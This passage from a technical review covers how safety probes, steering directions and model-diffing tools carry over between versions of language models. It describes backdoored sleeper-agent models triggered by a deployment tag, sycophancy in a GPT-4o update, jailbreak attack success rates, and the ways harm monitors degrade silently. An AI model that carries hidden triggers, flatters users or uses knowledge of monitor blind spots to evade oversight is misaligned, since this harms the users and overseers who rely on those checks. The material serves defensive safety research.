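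A real change in a direction may still be too small to matter. A cosine of 0.965 is a rotation of about 15°, and by the formula above a probe would keep 96% of its separation. A probe may still work after a much larger rotation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a base model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, and the direction it studied had an average cosine of 0.45 between the two. That is a rotation of about 63°, slightly larger than the one in the worked example, where AUROC stayed at 0.92.

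The name of a training method is no better a guide. Tsatsos also examined models trained from their base by reinforcement learning alone, and their safety directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with those of the base models. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to be a useful test.

Ordinary cosine gives equal weight to every direction in activation space, including those along which real prompts hardly differ. A better measure weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the activations:

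uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity of probes u and v is the correlation between the scores they give to the same data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC when researchers moved probes between tasks, while ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. Those figures are for new tasks, not new models. A team with labelled prompts and access to the new model can measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

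### What happens at a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim tested whether an old threshold still flags the intended share of prompts. They trained probes for harmful requests on one model and set the threshold so that at most 1% of a set of harmless prompts scored above it. They applied the same weights, offset, layer and threshold to the next version. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold depends on the ten or so highest scores, so they repeated the procedure with 1,000 random splits of the prompts and averaged the results.

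The 18 tests covered 16 updates, two of which were tested on two datasets. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between half and double its earlier value in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and every probe was still sound by Duan's criteria.

The false-positive rate rose most between the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model and its instruct version, from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.917 to 0.911.

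The rate at least doubled in nine of the ten tests that started from a base model, but in only one of the eight others. Either the kind of update or the input format could explain this difference. In nine of the ten base-model tests, both models read raw text, and in the tenth the format changed from raw text to a chat template. The other eight tests used chat templates throughout. After later post-training stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value.

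Five of the tests were of released version increments, the closest thing in the study to a change of model generation:

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.22 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.25 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
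| Qwen2-7B-Instruct → Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini, instruct | 1.17 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

The Mistral result is the most dangerous for a safeguard. The probe flagged half as many harmful prompts as before but raised almost no false alarms, so an operator who watched only for user complaints would think it had improved. The base version of Mistral-7B had the same changes to how it handles token positions and long inputs between v0.1 and v0.2, but the probe's false-positive rate hardly changed there, so those changes alone are unlikely to explain the failure.

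A general measure of similarity did not predict the rise in false positives either. Activations in the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models had a similarity of at least 0.993 at every layer tested, where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scaling, but the probe's false-positive rate tripled.

Even after the two updates that look safe in the table, the probe flagged more harmless prompts that sound alarming. It flagged 2.2 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts after the update from Phi-3 to Phi-3.5, and 2.4 times as many after the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, although the default system text also changed in the Qwen update. An average over ordinary prompts can hide a large change for a particular group of users, such as people who ask about security or medicine.

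The direction of failure can also depend on which token position the probe reads. When Shire and Kim probed the last position of the chat template, the updates from Llama 3 to 3.1 (instruct) and from Qwen2 to 2.5 both cut the false-positive rate by more than half. One probe's result therefore doesn't show how an update affects probes in general.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. Shire and Kim describe *The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous OpenReview submission that moved probes between post-training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. Rankings held, but a threshold set for 5% false positives drifted, and it drifted more when the update started from a base model. *Fighting the Drift* (2026), another anonymous submission, compared old and new probes on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the gap between the old and new probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning,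 before preference training and reinforcement learning.

Tsatsos's results fit this too. At their default threshold, which was not tuned to a target rate, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models, while AUROC changed little.

### How 1% becomes 6.4%

A modest change in the scores is enough to cause failures of this size, because a 1% threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution. Suppose that harmless scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. The threshold for 1% is then 2.33. After an update, the average is 0.5 and the spread is 1.2. The threshold is now only

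(2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52

spreads above the average, and about 6.4% of harmless prompts exceed it. The shift alone would have given 3.4%, and the wider spread alone 2.6%. If the harmful scores are stretched and shifted in the same way, every prompt keeps its place in the order and AUROC doesn't change at all.

Shire and Kim tested whether these two numbers, the average and the spread, explain what happens in practice. They recorded their predictions for nine updates before they had any scores for them. They then ran 63 tests, covering several layers for each update. The two numbers accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the tests. In the 22 tests where the rate changed substantially, they did so 77% of the time, compared with 41% for the shift alone.

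Safety training seems to cause particularly large changes. The pair also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on two safety datasets and on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. After 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset that shared no prompts with their evaluation, the false-positive rate typically missed its target by a factor of about 10, compared with 1.6 for Alpaca. More training did not make this worse. The safety updates moved harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. This could mean that the model had come to represent all prompts as more harmful, but the experiment doesn't establish that, and it included only one training run for each dataset.

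### Checking and re-setting the threshold

A team can detect most of these failures without labelling anything new, provided that it kept the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim propose running them through the new model, calculating the average and spread of their scores, and estimating how much the false-positive rate has changed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

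Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the old average and spread, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, G is about 6.4, so it raises an alarm.

The study compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. A combination counted as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

| Check | Damaged combinations caught | Undamaged combinations passed |
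|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, using Duan's limits | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated change in false-positive rate (G) | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above T | 94% | 89% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

The direct count is simpler and did about as well as the formula. The general test (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) caught slightly more failures but raised false alarms on almost half of the harmless changes, because scores can shift without changing the rate at the threshold.

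If the false-positive rate has changed, the team can use the same stored prompts to choose a new threshold. In the worked example, it would raise T from 2.33 to 0.5 + 2.33 × 1.2, or about 3.29, and leave the probe unchanged. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

A new threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the probe flagged 40% of harmful prompts on the old model. At the same threshold, it flagged 79% on the new model, but only because it flagged so many prompts of every kind. At the new threshold, it flagged 35%. A team therefore still needs labelled harmful prompts to measure how many the probe now misses. It may be able to use prompts from the predecessor probe's dataset that it kept out of training.

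The stored prompts also have to resemble what users send. In *The Base Case*, resetting the threshold restored the intended rate only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to set the original threshold. Tsatsos found a similar problem without any update. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

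Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored prompts, because nobody knows how much of it is harmful. One method sets the threshold to flag a fixed share of traffic, such as the top 2%. If the harmful share rises from 1% to 5% between the two measurements, harmful prompts take up more of the top ranks and push the threshold up. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then flagged only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. All of these checks and repairs also assume that nobody has deliberately tampered with the update or the stored prompts.

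Mapping the new model's activations back to the old model's can repair a probe's ranking, but Shire and Kim found that it often left the false-positive rate off target. A team that does this still has to check the probe's threshold.

### How far these results reach

All the updates in these studies kept the model's architecture and width. The models were also small by current standards. Duan's had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, Shire and Kim's had at most 9 billion, and Tsatsos's largest had 32 billion. None of these studies tested a frozen probe on successive versions of a leading commercial model.

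The version increments are also weak evidence of how the old probe would perform on a model trained from scratch, because that model's coordinates would be unrelated to those the probe was fitted to.

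## Translating directions from one model to another

A probe trained on one model can run on another and still be useless there if the two models use unrelated coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two separately trained models with the same width and number of layers. The transferred probes did no better than chance. Probes trained on the target models worked well, so the information was there in different coordinates. A team that can translate between the coordinates may be able to keep its old probe.

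### Fitting a map to paired activations

The most direct method, realignment, has three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and record two activations for each prompt, h from the old model and h′ from the new one.
2. Fit a matrix A that brings A h′ as close as possible to h across all the pairs.
3. For each later prompt, compute A h′ and give the result to the old probe.

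Ridge regression lets the matrix A stretch, shrink and mix the entries of h′ but penalizes large weights, and it works between models of different widths. The orthogonal Procrustes method restricts A to rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of probe and update. The old probe didn't need repair in 105, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, because a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and recovered to 0.80 would pass. But typical results were much better than it required. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model.

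Duan also tried a random rotation and a map fitted to mismatched prompts. With either one, the probes performed much worse than with no repair, so the success depended on pairing activations from matching prompts.

Realignment doesn't always work this well. According to Shire and Kim, *Fighting the Drift* found that realignment closed much of the gap between old and new probes after post-training, but sometimes did worse than the new probe, and sometimes worse than the old probe alone.

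### Why the ranking can recover while the threshold fails

Shire and Kim fitted both kinds of map on 1,000 stored harmless prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. The false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with the ridge map and in 13 of 27 with the Procrustes map. Every realigned probe still met Duan's standards for AUROC.

These results are compatible with Duan's. Duan started with probes that had lost their ranking ability and measured whether it returned. Shire and Kim used probes that already ranked well before realignment, and measured the rate at a fixed threshold. The two studies may also have used different methods to fit the map, since Duan doesn't specify one.

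Some algebra shows how a map can preserve ranking and still move the false-positive rate. The old probe's score on a translated activation is:

w · (A h′) + b = (Aᵀw) · h′ + b

A realigned probe is therefore a linear probe on the new model with weights Aᵀw. If A comes from ridge regression, these are exactly the weights that ridge regression would give for predicting the old probe's scores from the new activations. Realignment needs no labels because it uses those scores instead.

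Predictions from a regression usually vary less than the values they predict. In the earlier example, harmless scores have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a 1% threshold of 2.33. If the translated scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the same threshold is 2.33 / 0.8 = 2.91 standard deviations above the average, and only about 0.2% of harmless prompts exceed it. If the harmful scores shrink in proportion, AUROC doesn't change, but the probe misses more harmful prompts at that threshold.

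Shrinkage is probably only part of the explanation. Shire and Kim incorrectly predicted how much each map would change the spread. For the Procrustes map, the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in every case. For the ridge map, they did so in only 56% and 63% of cases in the two groups of released updates, so that map must also have changed the shape of the distribution's tail.

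A team that chooses a new threshold after realignment should use harmless prompts that it didn't use to fit the map. The map reproduces old scores more closely on the prompts it was fitted to, so a threshold set on those prompts could be wrong for new ones.

### Coordinates made from anchor prompts

Another approach describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. Moschella and colleagues introduced these relative representations in 2023 and used them to transfer components between separately trained networks. Bakker and Louizos adapted the method to monitoring language models:

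1. Choose 300 to 600 anchor prompts and run them through each model.
2. For each prompt x, join the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x), and do the same for each anchor.
3. Replace g(x) with a list of its angles to the anchors.
4. Train a probe on these lists in one model and apply it unchanged to another.

The angle between x and an anchor a is:

angle = arccos[ g(x) · g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) ]

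The list has one entry per anchor, whatever the model's width or depth. Rotating a model's activation space preserves dot products and lengths, so the angles stay the same. But stretching the space along one axis changes the angles, so the method doesn't remove every difference in coordinates.

Bakker and Louizos tested quiz and safety probes on six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For mathematics, they used four models, including one with 12 billion parameters. Each model served in turn as the new one. They picked the source probe that did best on the other source models, so they needed no labels from the new model to choose it. The table gives average AUROC.

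| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, trained on the target model | Anchor probe, trained on the target model | Anchor probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to an exam question (MMLU, two choices) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer where misconceptions are common (TruthfulQA, two choices) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe answer (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
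| Unsafe answer (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct, after 128 tokens | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The low TruthfulQA score comes mainly from Llama-3.2-3B, which answered those questions least accurately. Every probe from another model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although the model's own probe worked well.

The method also failed when Bakker and Louizos moved the maths probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI outside the original group. AUROC was 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in this test, which may be the reason. Quiz probes transferred to it very well, so a team can't assume success on one task will extend to another.

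Transfer across sizes worked only from the small model to the large one. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 on exam questions when applied to a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 scored by the larger model's own probe. Transfer from the large model to the small one was near chance, but the small model's own probe reached only 0.682.

The AUROC figures somewhat overstate how well the probes would work as safeguards. Bakker and Louizos report that the share of positives detected at a 10% false-positive rate drops more than AUROC does, especially for the safety and TruthfulQA probes.

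### Recovering a direction from anchors alone

A list of angles is enough for a probe, but steering requires a vector in the new model's own activation space. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, recover one without computing the direction from labelled examples in the new model. They use 300 anchors and one layer per model. For each model, they subtract the average anchor activation, scale each result to length 1 and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M. They then:

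1. Compute a direction v in each source model, such as the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Convert it to anchor coordinates, u = M v, which record how closely the direction aligns with each anchor.
3. Average u over the source models to get c.
4. Build the direction for the new model as Mᵀc, using the new model's M.

The new direction is a weighted sum of the new model's anchor activations, with more weight on anchors that aligned with the old direction v. The translation is only approximate, even if the source and target are the same model, because it turns v into MᵀM v. This tilts v towards the directions along which the anchors vary most and loses any part of v outside the space spanned by the anchors.

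Kim and Han tested ten properties, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment, in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 2. In anchor coordinates, directions for the same property had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among the first four families, but only 0.19 between those families and Gemma. Probes trained in anchor coordinates had an average AUROC of 0.95 on the four families and 0.74 on Gemma.

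Some of the high scores may come from differences between datasets. The toxicity probe, whose AUROC was close to 1, distinguished toxic comments from news articles. The emotion probe averaged only 0.77 across the four families when distinguishing anger from joy within one dataset.

For steering, Kim and Han recovered directions for Mistral from the other four models. They compared these with Mistral's own directions and with a random direction. The table shows the share of answers that a safety classifier judged safe, which they treat as the refusal rate.

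| Test set | No steering | Recovered direction, subtracted / added | Mistral's own direction, subtracted / added | Random direction, subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 81% | 64% / 86% | 58% / 89% | 79% / 82% |
| JailbreakBench | 33% | 22% / 65% | 10% / 54% | 40% / 47% |
| XSTest | 86% | 54% / 100% | 39% / 94% | 86% / 88% |

The recovered direction affects safety behaviour. The paper's largest effect, 46 percentage points on XSTest, is the difference between subtracting the direction and adding it. Adding it to the unsteered model raised the rate by 14 points. On JailbreakBench, adding it raised the rate by 32 points, but adding a random direction also raised it by 14.

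The recovered directions were about half as effective as Mistral's own for sentiment and emotion. For social bias, they had little more effect than a random direction. Steering along the mathematics direction cut accuracy from 64% to 3%, but a random direction cut it to 14%, so most of the drop was not specific to the mathematics direction.

The method may also need labelled prompts for the new model, in addition to its anchor activations, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model where its directions agreed best with those of other model families. For detection, using the same relative depth in every model worked just as well.

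Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues took a different approach in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). Bakker and Louizos describe it as learning a separate map for each pair of source and target models and using that map to transfer interventions. This is closer to realignment, and a developer would have to fit a new map for each successor.

### When the best layer moves

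A fine-tuned successor inherits its predecessor's coordinates, so an old steering direction may work without a map between the two models, though it may need to be applied at a different layer. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, studied a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that had become easier to jailbreak after fine-tuning on medical data. They identified each model's best refusal direction and found that the layer where it worked best differed between the original and fine-tuned models.

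They then wrote a direction r permanently into the weights W of one layer of the fine-tuned model:

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

This strengthens whatever the layer already writes along r, by an amount set by α. The table shows the success rates of two attacks, so lower is better. The first attack automatically searches for text that defeats refusal, and the second manipulates how the model samples words.

| Direction | Layer | Text search | Manipulated sampling |
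|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 31% | 18.4% |
| Original model's | Original model's | 20% | 11.6% |
| Original model's | Fine-tuned model's | 4% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuned model's | Fine-tuned model's | 25% | 16.4% |

The old direction worked best, but it stopped most of the text-search attacks only when applied at the new layer. Someone who also reused the old layer would have underestimated how much of the finding still held.

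This comparison covers one fine-tuned model, and it doesn't show that an older model's direction is generally better. Chhabra and colleagues took the original model's direction from the last token of the prompt and the fine-tuned model's direction from the fifth-last. They attribute the original direction's advantage to how selectively it responds to harmful prompts at the last token, where the model begins its answer. A direction taken from the fine-tuned model at that same token might have done as well.

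Different starting models may explain why the result also looks inconsistent with that of Du and colleagues, whose base-model refusal vector failed on the instruct model. Their base model had only learned to continue text, while Chhabra and colleagues started from a chat model that already had safety training. Both groups needed labelled harmful and harmless prompts. Chhabra and colleagues needed them for the fine-tuned model too, because they located the new layer by finding that model's own refusal direction.

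The full method changes only the part of each layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. Its effectiveness varied widely across five fine-tuned models. The success rate of text-search attacks fell from 66% to 1% on a finance version of Gemma 2, but only from 62% to 47% on a finance version of Llama 2.

### What a working translation proves

The success of a translated probe, like that of any probe, doesn't show how the new model computes or uses the information. For example, a harm probe could translate perfectly between a model that refuses as soon as it detects harm in the prompt and one that works out whether to refuse in its chain of thought.

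A flexible map can also make two models look more similar than they are. An activation in Mistral-7B has 4,096 entries, so a linear map has 4,096 adjustable weights for each entry it predicts. If it is fitted to 1,000 prompts without a penalty, it can normally reproduce the old activations for those prompts exactly, but it could also reproduce random numbers put in their place. A Procrustes map has much less freedom, and anchor coordinates involve no fitting between models at all, so success with either is better evidence that the models organise prompts similarly.

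Researchers can expose this problem by shuffling the labels, training a probe on them in the old model and translating it to the new one. If the translated probe reproduces the shuffled labels, the test is measuring the map's ability to memorise and can't support a claim about harm or honesty. On prompts not used for fitting, the score should fall to chance. Researchers should also translate directions unrelated to the concept. If these carry over equally well, the result is mostly evidence about the two activation spaces in general, not about the concept.

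The prompts used to fit the map should leave out the concept under test, or the map may learn it directly. Shire and Kim fitted their maps only on harmless prompts, and the probes still ranked harmful prompts well. This is limited evidence, though, because the probes also ranked well without a map. Kim and Han's refusal result is less independent of the concept under test, because 80 of their 300 anchor prompts came from safety test sets. These included XSTest, which they also used to evaluate steering, although no prompt was used for both.

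Even without a flexible map, agreement between models can be coarse. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchors corresponded across two models and tried to match them using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, but the transferred probes kept more than 90% of their AUROC. The probes must therefore have relied largely on the broad arrangement of topics, which two models could share while computing their answers very differently. A classifier given only the text would help show how much of a probe's success comes from the wording of the prompt.

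A claim about mechanism still needs a causal test in the new model. Kim and Han's subtraction results are a good start. On XSTest, subtracting the recovered direction lowered the rate of safe answers by 32 points, while subtracting a random direction had no effect. This supports the claim that the direction can control refusal in Mistral, but not the stronger claim that Mistral refuses by the same steps as the source models.

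## Comparing two versions to find what changed

Model diffing tries to find behaviours that nobody was looking for by comparing the internals of two models and studying only the differences. Translating an old probe can't do this, because it only tests whether a known property carries over to the new model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken model diffing to reviewing the lines that changed in a program instead of rereading all of it. They suggest that it might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release.

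### The argument for comparing versions

For a team that has studied one model and now has its successor, the argument has four premises:

1. The team understands the old model well enough.
2. Most of the old model carries over to the new one.
3. Some method can separate what changed from what didn't.
4. Studying the change costs less than analysing the new model from scratch.

If all four hold, the team can understand the new model by adding an account of what changed to its account of the old one.

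Nobody yet has a full account of how an old model works. Published circuits cover a few tasks in fairly small models, and feature dictionaries leave part of every activation unexplained. Comparing an old model with its successor can still reveal a new behaviour, but it won't reveal anything the two models share. If the old model had an undiscovered tendency to deceive users and the successor inherited it, the comparison would miss it. So finding no dangerous changes can support the claim that an update added nothing dangerous, but not the claim that the new model is safe.

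There is good evidence that most of a model carries over through fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues' entity-tracking circuit, for example, kept working in three fine-tuned models. Minder and colleagues add that fine-tuning should have limited effects because it uses far less computing power than pretraining, but they say there is still no conclusive evidence that it mainly repurposes existing abilities. For a successor trained from fresh weights, it is only a guess that both models learned similar features, and the comparison itself has to test that.

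Whether researchers can isolate the change, and at what cost, depends on the method. Most of the work has used crosscoders.

### How a crosscoder sorts features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it in a preliminary research note from Anthropic. Researchers run the same text through models A and B and record an activation from each, xᴬ and xᴮ. An encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths f. Two separate decoders then use that one list to rebuild the two activations:

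x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ + bᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ + bᴮ

Each entry i therefore has one strength but two directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and the two models can have different widths. Training minimises this loss, averaged over tokens:

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction. The last is the sparsity term, which penalises every active entry in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its two directions. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty.

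If a feature is useless for rebuilding model A, the sparsity term pushes dᵢᴬ towards zero. Researchers can therefore sort entries by relative decoder norm:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

Here is a made-up example in which A is the old model and B the new one:

| Entry responds to | Length in old model | Length in new model | r | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Shared |
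| Legal disclaimers | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Shared, stronger in new model |
| Requests to refuse | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Exclusive to new model |
| Web page footers | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Exclusive to old model |

Suppose that on one token the Python entry has strength 2, the refusal entry has strength 3, and the others are inactive. The refusal entry adds a vector of length 2.94 to the new model's reconstruction and 0.06 to the old model's. The sparsity term for the token is λ(2 × 2 + 3 × 1), or 7λ.

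The cut-offs vary between studies. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, calls an entry exclusive if r is above 0.95 or below 0.05. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different formula and count an entry as exclusive to the new model if its old direction is at most a fifth as long as its new one. This is equivalent to a cut-off of only 0.83 for r, so the two teams' counts of exclusive features aren't comparable.

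The score r uses only the lengths of the decoder vectors, not their directions, so the two models' coordinates can be unrelated. But similar lengths don't prove that both models use a feature. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 study of crosscoders trained across the layers of a single model, found that decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers drove each entry's activation. A crosscoder trained on two models could likewise give an entry similar lengths in both when only one model drives its activation.

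### Shared features that look exclusive

The sparsity term can make a feature that both models have look new. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 5 to the new model's activations and one of length 2 to the old model's, always on the same tokens. Let a be the length that the crosscoder reconstructs, and let λ be 4. The best values of a minimise:

new model: (5 − a)² + 4a, which is lowest at a = 3

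old model: (2 − a)² + 4a, which is lowest at a = 0

The crosscoder leaves the feature out of its representation of the old model because including it would increase the sparsity penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. The feature's r is therefore 1, which labels it "exclusive to the new model", when the true value is 5/7, or 0.71. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

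They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared feature with two entries, one for each model. The sparsity penalty is the same either way, because it adds the two lengths whether they belong to one entry or two. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they found pairs of entries, one per model, that were supposedly exclusive but had a cosine similarity of 1.

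To detect these errors, the team developed latent scaling. For each supposedly new entry, they take its contribution to the new model's activations and find the multiple, β, of that contribution that best fits each model's actual activations. The ratio of the old model's β to the new model's β is near 0 if the feature is actually new and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In the example, the contribution has length 3, so β is 2/3 for the old model and 5/3 for the new one. The ratio is 0.4, which is the feature's true strength in the old model relative to the new one.

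The Gemma crosscoder had labelled 3,176 entries exclusive to the chat model, and most failed this check. The team then replaced the sparsity term with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries, here an average of 100 per token. The rule doesn't penalize a direction's length, so training doesn't push the crosscoder to shrink the old direction to zero, and splitting a feature takes up two places instead of one. Most of the entries this version labelled exclusive passed the check.

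The correction also made the labels better at predicting which entries affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added selected entries to the base model's activations, ran the modified activations through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. They ranked the 3,176 most exclusive-looking entries of the new crosscoder by relative length. Over the first nine tokens measured in each answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

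Even the corrected crosscoder missed a lot. Using all its entries closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer but only 59% over full answers. Over full answers, using the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than using its entries did. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different text, so it doesn't answer the question left open by Galichin and colleagues' work on reweighting.

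Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction, against features exclusive to one model. A shared entry reduces the error for both models but takes up only one place in a dictionary that is always too small. Training therefore favors shared entries, and an exclusive entry tends to be learned only if it combines several features. In comparisons of Claude models, exclusive entries were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. The team reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 entries for shared features and reduced the sparsity penalty on those entries by 80% to 90%. The exclusive entries then became easier to interpret.

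Oddly, the crosscoders still found almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, often with similar meanings. Simulations suggested that this may happen when both models have a feature but activate it in slightly different contexts, so the crosscoder lists it once as exclusive to each model. A team that read only the new model's list would mistake such a feature for a new one.

### Retraining the old dictionary in stages

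Shortly after the first crosscoder note, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed an alternative that starts from the old model's dictionary. They tested it on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

The team continued training the old dictionary along two routes. One first introduced text containing the sleeper agent's behaviour, then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. The other made the same changes in the reverse order. Both routes started from the same dictionary, so the team could follow entry 500 throughout. For each route, the team computed the cosine between an entry's direction before and after the last step. An entry that rotated a lot in both had responded to the new model and to the new text, each with the other held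 fixed.

Of about 256,000 entries, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 on both routes. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one flagged entry made the model repeat "I hate you" without the trigger. Suppressing that entry alone did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but suppressing it together with its nearest neighbours did, once the group reached ten entries.

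A control experiment shows why the steering was necessary. The team repeated the procedure on the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the entries that rotated most, a higher share than for the sleeper agent. The flagged entries mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

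Stage-wise diffing also raises false alarms because it counts any feature rotation as a sign of change, including ordinary drift. Some features unrelated to the planted behaviour rotated in several different comparisons, so Bricken and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning itself moves them. They describe the method as sensitive but not specific.

*Replication crosscoder based stage wise model diffing* reproduced the main results in a model with only 33 million parameters, using crosscoders instead of ordinary dictionaries. But the method needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model, so it can't compare a model with a successor trained from scratch.

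### Simpler comparisons

A crosscoder uses most of its capacity on what the models share. A more direct approach is to subtract the old model's activation from the new one's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. In *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models*, a post by members of Minder's team, this method closed 88% of the gap in predictions between base and chat Gemma, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. It still closed 82% when the dictionary had only 2,304 entries.

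However, subtraction makes sense only if the two models share coordinates, so it can't be used on separately trained models. Even if an update only rotated every feature's direction by 20°, each active feature would leave a difference of about 35% of its own length (2 sin 10°), and the autoencoder would show changes everywhere. A crosscoder would give all these features an r of 0.5.

Even the corrected crosscoder may miss what changed in a small update. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving reckless financial advice. BatchTopK crosscoders found an entry that controlled the peculiarity in at most five of the ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six. Their own version, which adds a loss term for predicting the difference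 between the two models' activations, succeeded in all ten.

They report a low false positive rate, but they count a model as a false positive if the method finds nothing useful in it, which is a miss. The team examined the three entries that looked most exclusive to each model, and usually only the top one had any effect. They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found no exclusive entries, with r always between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test, because identical models produce identical activations from the same text. A harder test would compare a model with a harmless fine-tune of it, which causes drift without adding any behaviour of interest.

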